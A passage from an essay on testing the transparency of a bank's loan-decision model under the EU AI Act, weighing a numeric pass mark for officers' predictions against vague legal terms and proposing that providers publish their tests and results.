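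Three of the ten new applications should be ones that the model decides differently from experienced officers who have never seen the model. Someone who relies on ordinary judgement would then get about seven right and fail.

The figure of 54 was chosen to test whether at least 80% of all the bank's officers could pass. If only 80% could, a random sample of 60 would include 54 or more passes about 3% of the time, so a result that good is fairly strong evidence that the true share is higher. If 95% could pass, the model would meet the requirement about 97% of the time. The 80%, like the 8 out of 10, still needs a separate justification.

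The three loan officers in the original example would probably all fail this test. The engineers' high scores would no longer help, because the engineers do not decide applications. The bank would need a separate requirement for refused applicants, who have different questions and no training.

Obaidi and colleagues would probably object that this combines three requirements into one, since their guideline asks writers to cover one thing at a time. The bank could split it, but then a model might pass because enough officers can predict it and enough know when to distrust it, even if too few can do both.

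### Vague terms or numbers

Legislators have good reasons not to put a figure like 54 out of 60 into a law. The AI Act covers loan models, border control and medical devices, and no single pass mark would suit them all. Terms such as "appropriate and proportionate" let regulators demand more from a dangerous system than from a fairly harmless one, and they don't go out of date when a new kind of model appears. A fixed number would also encourage developers to choose easy questions. Fresz and colleagues declined to specify how to validate explanations, because existing evaluation methods can contradict one another. Legislators who required one of these methods now might pick a poor one.

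Courts can also make vague terms more precise over time, as the Court of Justice did when it ruled out formulas and complete descriptions. But this is slow, and someone needs the money and patience to sue. Until then, each company has to guess what the terms require, and it has an interest in guessing that they require little. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A bank that builds its own loan model can therefore decide for itself, before using it, that the model is sufficiently transparent.

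Vague requirements have already caused problems. The legislators delayed the high-risk duties for loan models by 16 months, partly because companies lacked standards and guidance, and warned of "divergent interpretation" among member states. The engineers at Daimler Truck had the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

A regulator can use numbers to catch a company that falls short, but only if the test measures something worth knowing. A law could require each provider to publish its information items, inspectors, pass mark and results, instead of setting a pass mark itself. The pass mark could then vary with the use, and a regulator could compare one bank's test with another's and reject one that was too easy. Providers would still set their own marks at first, and small companies would find the testing expensive. The duty could therefore begin with the systems that can do the most harm, as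 Canada's training requirement does.
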